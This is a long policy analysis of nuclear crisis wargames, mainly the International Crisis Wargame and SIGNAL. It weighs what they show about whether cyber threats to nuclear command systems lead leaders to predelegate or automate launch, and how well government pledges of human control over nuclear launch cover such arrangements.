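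Other crisis wargames are designed differently. In Island Intercept, players represent the United States and China in a crisis over Taiwan, use cards that describe cyber weapons, and face the results of each other's moves. Reddie and colleagues place it closest to engaging play. Using real countries makes the game vivid, but players may act out what they already believe about them. Like the International Crisis Wargame, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano's cyber escalation game used a fictional country and a scripted enemy, but it imitated the briefing papers of the US National Security Council.

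A high rating for analytical utility means that the design suits comparison, but the game may still have had too few teams, or the researchers may not have counted the outcome of interest.

### SIGNAL, with live opponents and hundreds of games

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and partner laboratories tried to combine interaction with experimental control in SIGNAL, the Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes a game among three invented countries, each run by one player. Two have nuclear weapons, and the third gets other advantages to compensate.

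A game lasts up to five rounds. In each round, players first bargain and threaten. They put tokens on the places they might act against and lay action cards face down. The backs of the cards show only whether an action is nuclear, conventional or economic. Players can place twelve tokens but only eight cards, so some threats have to be bluffs. They then take turns carrying out actions, and count their resources and points at the end of the round. Fixed rules and chance determine the results, so players don't need an umpire.

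The online version records every move and message, including cards that a player prepared and then withdrew after a threat. By the end of 2019 the team had usable data from 447 online games and 32 board games.

The main experiment tested whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield ones, make nuclear use more likely. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) reports 210 games in which both nuclear countries had only traditional high-yield weapons and 216 in which both also had tailored ones. Nuclear use was slightly more common with tailored weapons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

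With that many games, SIGNAL's margin of error on a difference between the two groups is at most about 10 percentage points. The real margin may be somewhat wider, because the game's rules allowed people to play repeatedly, and games that share a player are not fully independent. For the 57 and 58 teams in the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, the margin could be as much as 18 points.

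The choice of method can also change the result. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) gave survey respondents similar choices and found that tailored weapons increased escalation. The effect was smaller in the wargame. The survey and wargame differed in many ways, so this does not prove that interaction made people more careful, but it is a good reason not to assume that a one-move result would hold against a live opponent.

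SIGNAL's designers made major compromises to get a large sample. Each country had one player instead of a cabinet, and many online players came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Letchford and colleagues saw some players use nuclear weapons at random or provoke others for fun. Using a nuclear weapon in the game cost about as much as other military actions because the designers did not want to impose a taboo, but this also removed some of the restraint that a cabinet would feel. The large sample doesn't correct any of these problems, but it does reduce chance error, which is a weakness of League and Dawson's AI games because they ran each one only a few times.

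SIGNAL's main advantage for studying automation is that players face the consequences of their earlier decisions. A player who installed an automatic launcher in the first round could see it misfire in the third.

### A game designed to test automation

A follow-up could keep the Gray Region crisis and the cabinet but drop the exploit so that it does not obscure the teams' motives. Half the teams would learn of a vulnerability in their own NC3, and the organisers would balance the two groups within each site.

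Each team would first write a plan in its own words, as before. After collecting it, the facilitator would hand out a second form with three ways to handle a loss of communications:

- The cabinet keeps launch authority and tries to restore contact through a backup link.
- Two officers may launch if they have lost contact and sensors report a nuclear explosion.
- A machine launches if it has lost contact and sensors report a nuclear explosion, with no human decision.

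The first plan would show how many teams think of delegation or automation unprompted, and the second form would show how many choose it once they know it is available. The officers and the machine have the same trigger, so a preference between them would reflect whether people or a machine makes the decision. Letchford and colleagues recommend including options that go against the researchers' hypothesis as well as options that fit it, and the backup link serves that purpose.

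The form should also state how often each arrangement fails. For example, officers might launch by mistake in 1 crisis in 200. Some teams would read that the machine does so in 1 crisis in 1,000, and others would read 1 in 50. Varying both the vulnerability and the machine's error rate would create four groups. If teams chose the machine equally often at both error rates, they would probably be reacting to the idea of guaranteed retaliation without weighing the risk of an accident.

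Before the first game, the researchers should publish their hypotheses and say which comparison matters most. The written plans would need the same blind coding as the existing ones.

The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect:

| Share choosing automation without a vulnerability | Share with a vulnerability | Teams needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | About 125 |
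| 10% | 20% | About 400 |

These figures give an 80 per cent chance of finding the effect at the usual significance level. The original 115 teams were almost enough to detect the larger effect, so counting the orders in their existing plans is more worthwhile. Detecting the smaller effect would take about 2,000 players and probably an online version of the game.

After the teams hand in the second form, the organisers could tell a random half of them that their arrangement had produced a false alarm, describe what happened next, and ask everyone to choose again. This would not affect the first comparison, because it comes after the main measurement, and it would show whether teams that wanted a machine to launch still want that after learning of a false alarm.

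## Whether players' choices show what leaders would do

Suppose a full count of the response plans showed that teams ordered automation more often after learning of a vulnerability. That would settle the matter for the 115 teams, but a president or prime minister might still act differently. External validity is how far a study's result holds for other people and settings. Anyone who wants to get from the players to real leaders has to argue roughly as follows:

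1. The players took the crisis seriously.
2. They resembled the leaders who would decide in a real crisis.
3. They had similar options and faced similar constraints.
4. Leaders who learned of such a threat would therefore feel a similar pull towards predelegation or automation.

The conclusion is modest, since a leader can be tempted and still resist. Even so, each premise has problems, and those problems don't all bias the result in the same direction.

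### Understanding a crisis and fearing it

In 1966, Schelling remarked that players came to see a game as something that could be real. Schneider and colleagues take the remark from a Defense Department report on two games that government officials played in January and February of that year. Officials may become absorbed in an imaginary crisis more easily than graduate students or software engineers do, so the remark doesn't necessarily apply to the later game.

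The comprehension check shows more directly that the virtual players were paying attention, since 97.5 per cent of them passed it, compared with 73 per cent in the matching survey. Many teams also wrote about the Gray Region's port, which the briefers had not highlighted and which only the players' booklets described.

A player can know that Other State is considering a nuclear strike, and correctly answer a question about it, without feeling afraid, because the player is in no real danger. People who play poker for matchsticks understand the odds as well as people who play for their savings, but they bet more freely. So although a low comprehension score is a good reason to distrust a survey, a high score shows only that players understood the threat they were meant to fear.

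Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake. He gives three reasons: nobody dies in a game, no subordinate commander protests about the danger, and players don't have to plan for what comes after the last move. He recalls that players in Cold War games often lost groups of amphibious ships because they had left them in exposed positions.

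If Rubel is right, real leaders would probably use nuclear weapons less often than the 9 per cent of teams that did so in the second scenario. The effect on decisions to automate is harder to work out, because it depends on how players weigh the harm from an enemy attack against the harm from a false launch. If players feel both harms at a tenth of their real weight, their choice about automation stays the same.

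The choice can change if the game reduces players' concern about one harm more than the other. In the earlier example, automation cut the chance of attack by 0.4 percentage points and added a 0.5 per cent chance of a false launch, so a cabinet that thought the two harms equally bad should have kept control. Suppose players give an attack a tenth of its real weight, because the scenario threatens one, but give a false launch only a twentieth, because the game ends before a machine could misfire. The attacks prevented would then count for 0.04 and the added false launches for 0.025, so the same cabinet would choose the machine. Rubel's point about tomorrow suggests that the game probably made automation look better in this way. However, a real leader who expected to die within the hour might care much more about assured retaliation than any player did.

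Some people who had experienced both thought that games came close to real crises. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik 2019) quotes John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who knew Schelling's games and then lived through the Cuban missile crisis, as saying that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Players in the International Crisis Wargame could be solemn about using nuclear weapons, and one called firing them "a Rubicon we did not want to cross first".

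Players' own experience may also affect how seriously they take a game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of political-military wargaming at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, many of the people there had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few of them were cavalier about nuclear war.

These examples do not fully answer Tecott's (2022) objection in *Article Review 157*. She writes that if the real stakes are the destruction of cities and the deaths of millions, it is a leap to conclude that players would think and behave as policymakers would under such stress. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, list self-control among the sources of risk in a nuclear crisis, and a three-hour game is unlikely to strain players' self-control much.

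Making the game more gripping might help, but Regnier reports that critics of wargames have mainly focused on how immersion can shape players' thinking and their view of the world. A player absorbed in a story about hackers disabling the arsenal may be learning the designers' idea of a nuclear crisis as well as revealing their own reaction.

### Senior officials and other players

The players ranged from students to a former head of state, but as the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out, "the public does not make decisions about using nuclear weapons". The closest evidence about those who do is in Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), which uses declassified records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972 in which senior American officials faced a possible nuclear war.

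The officials decided against launching nuclear attacks. Pauly looked for their reasons in the records, which include long discussions after the games, and found these:

| Reason for restraint | Games in which players mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| No military need for nuclear weapons | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

Officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s, according to Ludvik. This suggests that games with students exaggerate how readily leaders would use nuclear weapons.

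Schneider noticed much less difference among her own players. She told The Record that cyber experts and nuclear experts play crises "very similarly" and differ mainly in nuance. For example, a cyber expert might think of calling up the National Guard to strengthen homeland defence. Both nuclear and cyber experts were among the players who used the exploit against Other State's NC3.

Both observations could be correct. Pauly compared senior officials with undergraduates, while Schneider compared people with different specialities, and a specialist who has never advised a president may not play like someone who has. Most experts in her game also shared a team with non-experts, who may have moderated or encouraged them.

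Schneider and colleagues suggest that future research break the results down by type and level of expertise. The existing sample is so small that only very large differences would show. If half of the 59 or so teams with a vulnerability had a nuclear expert, the margin of error in comparing the two halves could be as much as 25 percentage points.

Schneider and colleagues think the nuclear taboo held back most of their players, but Ludvik reads Pauly's counts as a sign that few policymakers shared such a taboo. If officials held back because they feared retaliation, they might behave quite differently with a cyber exploit that was expected to disable the enemy's missiles. The game's results fit this explanation, since at least eight of the nine teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit.

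Officials who are cautious about firing nuclear weapons may still be willing to delegate the decision. The officials in Pauly's wargames showed restraint, but when the games were played, the US government let senior commanders launch without the president in some circumstances, under predelegated authority that Eisenhower had first approved in 1957. Pauly studied whether officials would use nuclear weapons, so his results do not show whether they would refuse to hand over the decision.

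Real leaders may also decide differently from the teams. According to H-Diplo | RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* (2023), Pauly and McDermott emphasise that the burden of choice in a nuclear crisis falls heavily on individual leaders, and that brinkmanship depends on their character and state of mind. In the game, a small group could vote, and at least one group overruled its head of state, whereas an American president can order a launch alone. A dictator who fears a coup might want an automated launch system because he distrusts the people a cabinet would consult, and no player had that motive.

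### What players could order and leaders could not

A team could order automatic retaliation by writing a sentence, but a real government would need years to design the system, connect it to the weapons, test it and settle who had the legal authority to switch it on. Even a cyber attack needs some of this preparation. Schneider told The Record that US Cyber Command has the authority to carry out offensive operations, but that each one must still go through a tasking process that includes lawyers.

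Some crisis games use an umpire to deal with unrealistic orders. In one type, described on the publisher Macmillan's website, the umpire "rules out impossible actions", and players may not invent a weapon that kills all their enemies at the push of a button. An automatic launcher is much less fanciful, but an umpire might well have told Our State's cabinet that it would have to wait five years for one.

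Leaving out a real constraint can produce a misleading result, as Rubel shows with a Naval War College game from 2000. A few experts played the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed them to decide quickly and aggressively. This allowed the military players to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was very good, but Rubel thinks the leadership's role was too unrealistic to support that conclusion. Similarly, automation may have looked attractive in the International Crisis Wargame because nobody had to wait or pay for it.

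Umpires can also introduce bias. Lawfare warns that game designers who decide what happens next can push a game towards the result a sponsor wants, and recommends controlled experiments instead. But the designers could have included a constraint without an umpire by stating in every booklet that a new launch system takes at least five years to build. The teams would still have been comparable, and their orders would have been more realistic.

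The delay matters less for predelegation, which is much quicker to arrange. It also matters much less if a country already has a system like Perimeter and only needs to turn it on.

The exploit was also easier to rely on than a real one would be. Computer networks change constantly, Schneider explained, so a cyber attack that worked two hours ago might fail now. A leader who had heard this from military advisers might be less willing to build a whole plan around such an exploit.

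### If governments choose automation in peacetime

Because an automatic launcher takes years to build, most governments that wanted one would have to choose it in peacetime. The decision would resemble other large military purchases. In 2017, for example, the United States began a major programme to modernise its nuclear forces, including more than $77 billion to replace old analogue command systems with digital ones. Legislators, engineers, budget officials and commanders argue over such programmes for years, and they can consider alternatives missing from the handout, such as extra communication links.

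A game about a cabinet with fifty minutes to decide is poor evidence of what planners would choose, but some of the players' reasoning would still apply. A planner who reads that hackers could block the launch order has the same reason as a player to want a weapon that needs no order. American planners also have to think about this problem regularly, because the Pentagon carries out a cyber assessment of NC3 every year. Long deliberation could make automation less attractive, because somebody is likely to ask about false alarms, or more attractive if a military service or a contractor came to depend on the programme.

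The wargame is more relevant if a government buys a system it can switch on and off. The buyers might approve it because they expect it to stay off. Years later, a cabinet in a crisis could learn that its communications were vulnerable and know it could automate retaliation immediately. That cabinet would be in much the same position as the players, so the players' orders are better evidence of whether a government would switch such a system on than of whether it would buy one.

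### What a wargame can make known

Scholars of wargaming disagree about how much anyone can learn from players' decisions. Rubel considers knowledge valid if it is useful for solving problems. He argues that wargames can produce such knowledge but can never truly predict what will happen, because war depends on thousands of small events that no single decision-maker controls. He calls this knowledge "indicative", meaning that it points to possibilities and to potential links between causes and effects. He also warns that a poor game can produce "valid-looking garbage".

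Rubel borrows a scale from John Hanley that ranks problems by how much is unknown about them. At one end, everything is known and an engineer can calculate the answer. Problems in the middle depend on chance with known odds, or on an opponent's free choice. At the other end, people understand too little to define the problem in those terms.

A nuclear crisis in which hackers may have disabled the launch system is highly uncertain. Schneider and colleagues made it more manageable by scripting the enemy's actions and telling teams that the cyber attack would probably work, but this left out much of what would determine how a real crisis ended.

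By some definitions, the International Crisis Wargame is not a wargame. Rubel accepts the writer Peter Perla's definition, which requires decisions by players representing the opposing sides. A statement from the German defence institute GIDS (2021) adds that someone must work out the results of those decisions, so that players have to deal with them in later rounds. Rubel has little respect for events in which the only data are what people said around a table, but he counts plans and decisions as proper game results, and the response plans were both.

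The lack of a live opponent matters more than the label. War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, describes a student who wrote a tightly argued paper and then tried to apply its argument in a wargame. Another student, playing the enemy, adapted and exploited the plan's weaknesses, and it failed within minutes. "I thought I understood this problem when I wrote it," the first student said. "I didn't." The cabinets that ordered automatic retaliation had no opponent to expose the weaknesses in their plans this way.

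Rubel also gives a reason to take the game seriously. He points out that when players in mock headquarters pass each other messages, the communication is real even though the war is imaginary, and that simple games of this kind can yield valid statistics if researchers run them many times. The same is partly true of the cabinets, in which about five people actually read a warning, argued about it and agreed on a response. The game is therefore better evidence of how groups reason about such a warning than of what frightened leaders would do.

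Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, make a stronger case for using games to study decisions. They emphasise ecological validity, which is how closely behaviour in a test matches behaviour in the real world. Tecott lists the four advantages they claim over other methods. The International Crisis Wargame, which Schneider also helped design, had only some of them:

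| Claimed advantage of wargames | International Crisis Wargame |
|---|---|
| They immerse players more deeply | Probably more than a survey, for about three hours |
| Elite players resemble real decision-makers | True of some players |
| Players interact as decision-makers do | Within the cabinet, but not with an enemy |
| Players face the consequences of their decisions | No |

Rautenbach is similarly optimistic, writing that wargames produce data with more external validity than surveys or interviews do. Tecott answers that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough to show what leaders would do. She advises researchers to use real-world evidence where it is available and to keep games for topics on which it is scarce. Cyber attacks on nuclear command systems are one such topic.

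Tecott also disagrees with Lin-Greenberg and colleagues about prediction, but here she thinks they are too modest. They advise designers to "strive for realism, not prediction". She thinks that if a game shows what causes a behaviour, it should also help people estimate how likely that behaviour is. She seems right, because when Schneider and colleagues say that cyber vulnerabilities "encourage" automation, they are already predicting that automation will be more common where leaders know of a vulnerability.

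Other writers are more sceptical. War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* recommends using wargames to learn rather than to prove things, partly because there is often no data on future weapons or opponents. Lawfare warns analysts against reusing military games to study political questions such as deterrence and escalation. That warning applies less to the International Crisis Wargame, because its designers built it to study a political question.

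### Four claims about leaders

People can use the players' orders to support claims of very different strength:

| Claim about leaders | What would support it | What the game provides |
|---|---|---|
| They could reason this way | A few credible examples | Several |
| They might do so for these reasons | Players' explanations | Some, mostly brief |
| A cyber threat makes it likelier | Comparable counts, and a reason to think leaders respond like players | No published counts for automation or predelegation |
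| They would do it at a certain rate | Evidence from real crises | Almost nothing |

**Leaders could reason this way.** The game supports this claim, but history supports it better. Eisenhower predelegated launch authority and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, so real governments have already accepted arguments of this kind. The game also shows that some people reach the same conclusion when the threat comes from hackers, and can do so in under an hour. Even a wargame played only once is useful for this purpose, because one example is enough to show that something is possible.

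**The game offers some evidence of why leaders might automate launch decisions.** Players' plans and survey answers suggest that they wanted to be able to retaliate even if communications were lost, hoped to make Other State doubt that its exploit would work, and in at least one case distrusted digital equipment. Panda and Reddie think much of a wargame's value lies in such evidence of how and why people decide, and they consider a discussion after the game essential for getting it. In the International Crisis Wargame, most of this evidence came from written surveys.

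Players' reasons are hard to classify even when the records are good. In a 1972 game from Pauly's study, the participants saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced and doubted that anyone could promise it would not escalate. Pauly recorded this as fear of retaliation. Ludvik thinks it also shows that the players saw no military need for nuclear weapons, and he finds roughly a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. The brief passages about "dead hand" orders and an "autonomous level" leave much more room for disagreement.

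The game could support the claim that a cyber threat makes leaders more likely to delegate or automate nuclear launches if researchers published the missing counts for teams with and without a cyber vulnerability. Leaders wouldn't have to behave exactly like players for the claim to hold. Suppose that 20 per cent of teams with a vulnerability and 4 per cent of the others delegated or automated launches. If leaders were half as likely as players to do so, with or without a vulnerability, the rates would fall to 10 and 2 per cent, but leaders with a vulnerability would still be five times as likely to delegate or automate launches.

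The effect would be smaller if leaders already knew about the weakness. The handout was alarming news to the players, and nothing in their materials had prepared them for it. Leaders who had read several years of reports about weaknesses in their command system might hardly react to another. They might also have ordered a repair or a backup link long before the crisis.

**They would do it at a certain rate.** The game cannot support this claim, because the designers chose how often the threat appeared. About half of the teams learned that an enemy could probably cut off their entire arsenal, which has no known equivalent in a real crisis. To estimate how often a crisis would lead to automatic retaliation, a researcher would have to multiply three probabilities:

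- that the government learns of such a weakness;
- that it has an automatic system it can use;
- that it then decides to switch the system on.

With invented values of 10, 5 and 20 per cent, the answer is 0.1 per cent of crises. Raising the first two values to 50 per cent makes it 5 per cent, fifty times as high. A wargame can help estimate only the last value.

Bennett suggests studying real cases in which leaders came close to using nuclear weapons. Secrecy makes any list of these cases incomplete and biased, but the list can still establish a minimum level of risk. Researchers could compile a similar list of governments that delegated or automated launch authority, and note whether each did so during a crisis or in peacetime.

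## What the results can be used for in nuclear policy

The American, British and French governments had promised to keep people in control of nuclear launch before Schneider and colleagues published the wargame's results in August 2023, so the game isn't needed to argue for such promises. It can help identify what the promises leave out and when governments might find them hard to keep.

### What governments have promised

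The American promise is a sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of government policy. It commits the United States to keeping "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Two former officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss its history in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. McGuire proposed a pledge at the White House in mid-2021, the year a national commission on AI recommended limits, and recalls that Defense Department staff found the idea weird. He thinks it got into the review almost because the staff had bigger things to worry about. According to Vaddi, Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later in 2022.

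In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", according to the text in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*. Those safeguards include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, claims in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it ensures human control over the final authorisation. The wording is weaker than that, because it states a policy without prohibiting anything or setting a penalty.

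After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, both governments' accounts of the meeting contained the same sentence on human control of nuclear use. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) equates this with the policy in the American act. Vaddi, who worked on the issue in government, says the statement is much simpler than the 2022 pledge and would not call it an agreement. Scharre and Depp consider it a valuable first step.

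India told a UN meeting in October 2026 that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports.

Russia's position is harder to establish. It voted against a 2025 resolution in which the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

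Those votes can't mean that all six states want machines to launch their weapons, because three of them had already promised not to allow it. They may have objected to the Assembly's wording because it covers the whole command system. Britain and France did not oppose a more general resolution on military AI at the same meeting, so they probably objected to something specific in the nuclear text. Russia opposed both resolutions, which is little evidence of whether a person or a machine would order a Russian launch.

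Treaty conferences have not settled the matter either. The 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nine nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but none of the nine attended the conference, as WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports.

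### A ban on machine decisions still allows machine advice

Section 1638 also supports using AI in early warning, secure communications and planning. McGuire says people sometimes misstate the American position as "no AI in NC3", which he calls "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to bring large benefits in detecting attacks and wants the limit to apply only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US military already uses AI for some of this work. The head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission of analysing data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

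American lawmakers have mostly sought to keep AI out of the launch decision itself. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The draft omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), from the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, announces a bill that would also prohibit using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

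The committee sent its draft to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, according to Small Wars Journal. The draft was not yet law in the autumn, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged Congress to include such limits. The previous year's act seems to have added no rule on AI and launch, since the overview in the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists none.

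MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Defense Department policy already keeps people involved in decisions on nuclear use. A statute would still be useful because an administration can rewrite its policies quickly. On 5 June 2026, for example, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and told it to remove unnecessary barriers to deploying AI.

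Advice is harder to separate from decisions in practice than in a statute. The 2022 pledge requires a human to take part in "informing" the president as well as in carrying out the order. Sending the president an AI warning that nobody had checked would therefore seem to break the pledge, though it would not break a ban on machine decisions.

Human review can also become a formality. In one example Rautenbach gives from conventional war, Israeli officers reportedly took as little as 20 seconds to approve targets listed by an AI system called Lavender. He cautions that the account comes from six unnamed officers and remains largely unverified. If a rule required only that a human make the launch decision, a president who had ten minutes to approve an AI system's recommendation would satisfy it, even with little understanding of the reasons for the recommendation.

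### What the promises leave out

The main American and US–China commitments would have stopped few of the orders that players clearly gave. The table applies the wording of these commitments to three arrangements from the wargame and the Cold War. The entries are interpretations, and a government's lawyers might read that wording differently.

| Arrangement | US pledge, 2022 | US law, section 1638 | US–China statement, 2024 | Senate draft, 2026 |
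|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predelegation to officers | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Dead hand with an officer in the last step | Doubtful | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |
| Automated launch, switched on in an emergency | Ruled out | Against policy if it uses AI | Probably ruled out | Ruled out |

Predelegation meets the human-control requirement in all four texts, because an officer with advance authority is a human in control. The Naval War College team that told its commanders to retaliate for an attack on NC3 could have signed all four without changing that order.

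A dead-hand system like Perimeter, with an officer in the bunker, would satisfy most of the pledges. It may not satisfy the 2022 pledge, because machines alone would judge whether the leaders were dead and then hand over authority to the officer. It is unclear whether that counts as "informing" a president who can no longer decide anything.

The promises cover emergency automation better than any other arrangement, but section 1638 applies only to AI. A few sensors wired to a missile, with fixed rules for when to fire, might not count as AI. The Senate draft avoids this gap by also covering autonomy.

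One could also argue that a president who switches on an automatic launcher has already made the decision and that the machine only carries it out. This argument makes a promise of human control over "the decision" alone easier to evade than the 2022 pledge, which also requires a human in the execution.

### Keeping a peacetime promise in a crisis

Governments made these pledges while they were in contact with their weapons. In the wargame, some cabinets considered giving up control when they learned they might lose contact, so a leader in the same position might want to abandon or reinterpret a pledge.

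Schneider and colleagues varied only the cyber handouts, so their results can't show whether a public pledge of human control would have kept any team from automating launch decisions. To test this in a later game, researchers could take the teams with a cyber vulnerability and tell half of them that Our State had publicly made such a pledge. They would then count how many of those teams kept the pledge, withdrew it or found a way round it.

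The easiest way round a pledge that restricts only machines would be predelegation. A cabinet that wanted assured retaliation could give submarine captains launch authority in advance and truthfully say that humans remained in charge. The pledge could therefore move the risk to officers without reducing it much.

To close that gap, a government would have to decide in peacetime who may launch if communications fail, what evidence they need, and when their authority ends. It can guard against launches by machines more simply, by not building an automated launch system. A promise not to build or install such a system would be more useful in a crisis than a promise not to use one, because frightened leaders could abandon either promise within hours but would still need years to build the system.

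### Networks that can lose a hub

The first recommendation in the 2023 article is to make nuclear networks more resilient. Schneider and colleagues advise governments to rely less on large hubs, spread out the nodes and add routes between command posts. They don't propose going back to floppy disks, and they doubt that anyone can remove every cyber vulnerability.

More communication routes make a launch order more likely to arrive, whether or not the automation finding holds. They also weaken the argument for a dead hand.

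Schneider and colleagues also argue, on psychological grounds, that an attacker who is less sure of success is more likely to hold back. The game only weakly supports this. Doubts about their own weapons restrained teams, but doubts about their cyber attack had much less effect. Most teams with the exploit used it after the invasion, although their handout didn't say how long it would last, and some teams planned the attack without any access. People this confident might also attack a resilient network, and discover afterwards that the enemy could still launch.

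### Leaving the other side's NC3 alone

The case for restraint in attacking NC3 rests mainly on what teams did with the exploit. It would hold even if no team had mentioned automation, because a government that loses contact with its missiles may think a nuclear strike is about to follow. The automation finding adds the danger that the target may have ordered officers, or programmed a machine, to launch in response to such an attack.

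Schneider and colleagues warn that a norm of restraint may be difficult to reach. Governments would have to hold back with no real way of verifying that their rivals were doing the same. Inspectors can check a ban on a type of missile by counting missiles, but they would have nothing to count under an agreement not to enter computer networks.

Unequal rivals might find restraint even harder than the wargame's two equal countries did. When the survey asked how a stronger or weaker enemy would have changed their plans, at least 40 per cent of respondents in every case said they would have done more in cyberspace. These answers are only guesses, since nobody played that version of the game.

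A government could still refrain from attacking on its own, because a rival that thinks it is losing its deterrent is dangerous whether or not that rival has hacked anyone. But the government would give up an attack that might limit the damage if nuclear war were about to start anyway.

### Talking about automation before a crisis

Schneider and colleagues also want governments to discuss the dangers of automation, predelegation and digital manipulation, and to reach a shared understanding of how accidents could happen. This recommendation relies most on the automation finding, though less than it may seem, because a machine or an isolated officer could launch by mistake however many teams wrote orders delegating launch decisions to them. The orders are still a reason to hold these discussions early, since they show that a worried group can come up with the idea in under an hour.

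They go further and write that their research "demonstrated the lack of shared norms around digital safety", but it didn't really test that. The players came from more than thirty countries, but they all played the same side, and nobody asked them to negotiate with another government.

Useful talks would have to be more specific than the Lima statement. Each government could say whether a cyber attack alone would ever activate advance launch authority, without revealing who holds that authority or how the system works. Even a false denial would make it harder for that government to use such a trigger as a threat.

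The last piece of advice, that leaders should be wary of how their own biases could distort a crisis, is sensible but offers few concrete steps.

### Proud Prophet and its reputation

Wargames can affect policy without precise measurements. Rautenbach opens his case for experimental wargames with Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that devastated the world. He writes that it shocked the participants and "contributed to a shift in US policy" away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

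That may be true, but he gives no evidence for it. A historian would need to show what officials believed and planned before the game, what they changed afterwards, and that somebody with authority over the plans gave the game as a reason. The timing proves little. In the same year, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise called Able Archer seems to have alarmed Moscow, and either event could have made American officials doubt that they could control a nuclear war. People are also more likely to retell the story of a game if policy later moved in the direction it suggested.

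The film *WarGames* has a clearer connection to policy because the order of events is known. The film came first, then President Reagan's review, then the 1984 directive. It is still unclear how much officials would have done without the film.

A game can also have no effect on policy because it didn't cover the relevant question. The Cold War games that Pauly studied were about using nuclear weapons, so they gave the government little reason to reconsider who could launch them.

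The International Crisis Wargame has no obvious link to the American promise, which McGuire traces to events in 2021, two years before the article appeared. Encode describes working on section 1638 with the staff of the armed services committees. Officials may have heard about the game before the article appeared, or even played it, but proving that it influenced them would require the same kind of records as proving the claim about Proud Prophet.

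### How much evidence is enough

The case for acting now is that governments are already putting AI into nuclear command systems. In a speech on human control, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball calls for "immediate and decisive action", partly because New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in 2026. Rautenbach wants governments to fund experimental wargames while they can still shape policy in advance. On this view, evidence collected after a real cabinet has automated its weapons would come too late.

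The other view is that one game series, with no published count of automation orders, is a poor reason to change how a country controls its arsenal. Which view is right depends on what a measure costs. Let p be the chance that the danger leads to war in a given year, r the share of that danger that the measure removes, H the harm from the war and C the measure's cost. The measure is worth taking if:

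p × r × H > C

Suppose that p is 1 in 10,000, the measure removes 1 per cent of the danger, and the war would do $10 trillion of damage, counting only money. The measure is then worth up to $10 million a year. Talks between governments, clearer pledges and exercises in which communications fail could plausibly cost less than that. A plausible danger is enough to justify such measures, and the wargame helps to show that the danger is plausible.

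A change of posture is different because it can create a risk of war of its own. For example, a government could forbid its submarine captains to launch without a fresh order. This would reduce the danger of a mistaken launch, but an enemy might then think that it could escape retaliation by killing the leaders. If the change adds a chance q of an equally harmful war, it reduces the overall danger only if:

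p × r > q

The harm cancels out of the comparison, so the severity of a nuclear war no longer helps to decide. With the same invented numbers, p × r is one in a million, and a change that added two in a million to the risk of enemy attack would make the country less safe. Anyone recommending such a change would need reasonable estimates of both risks, and the wargame doesn't provide either estimate.

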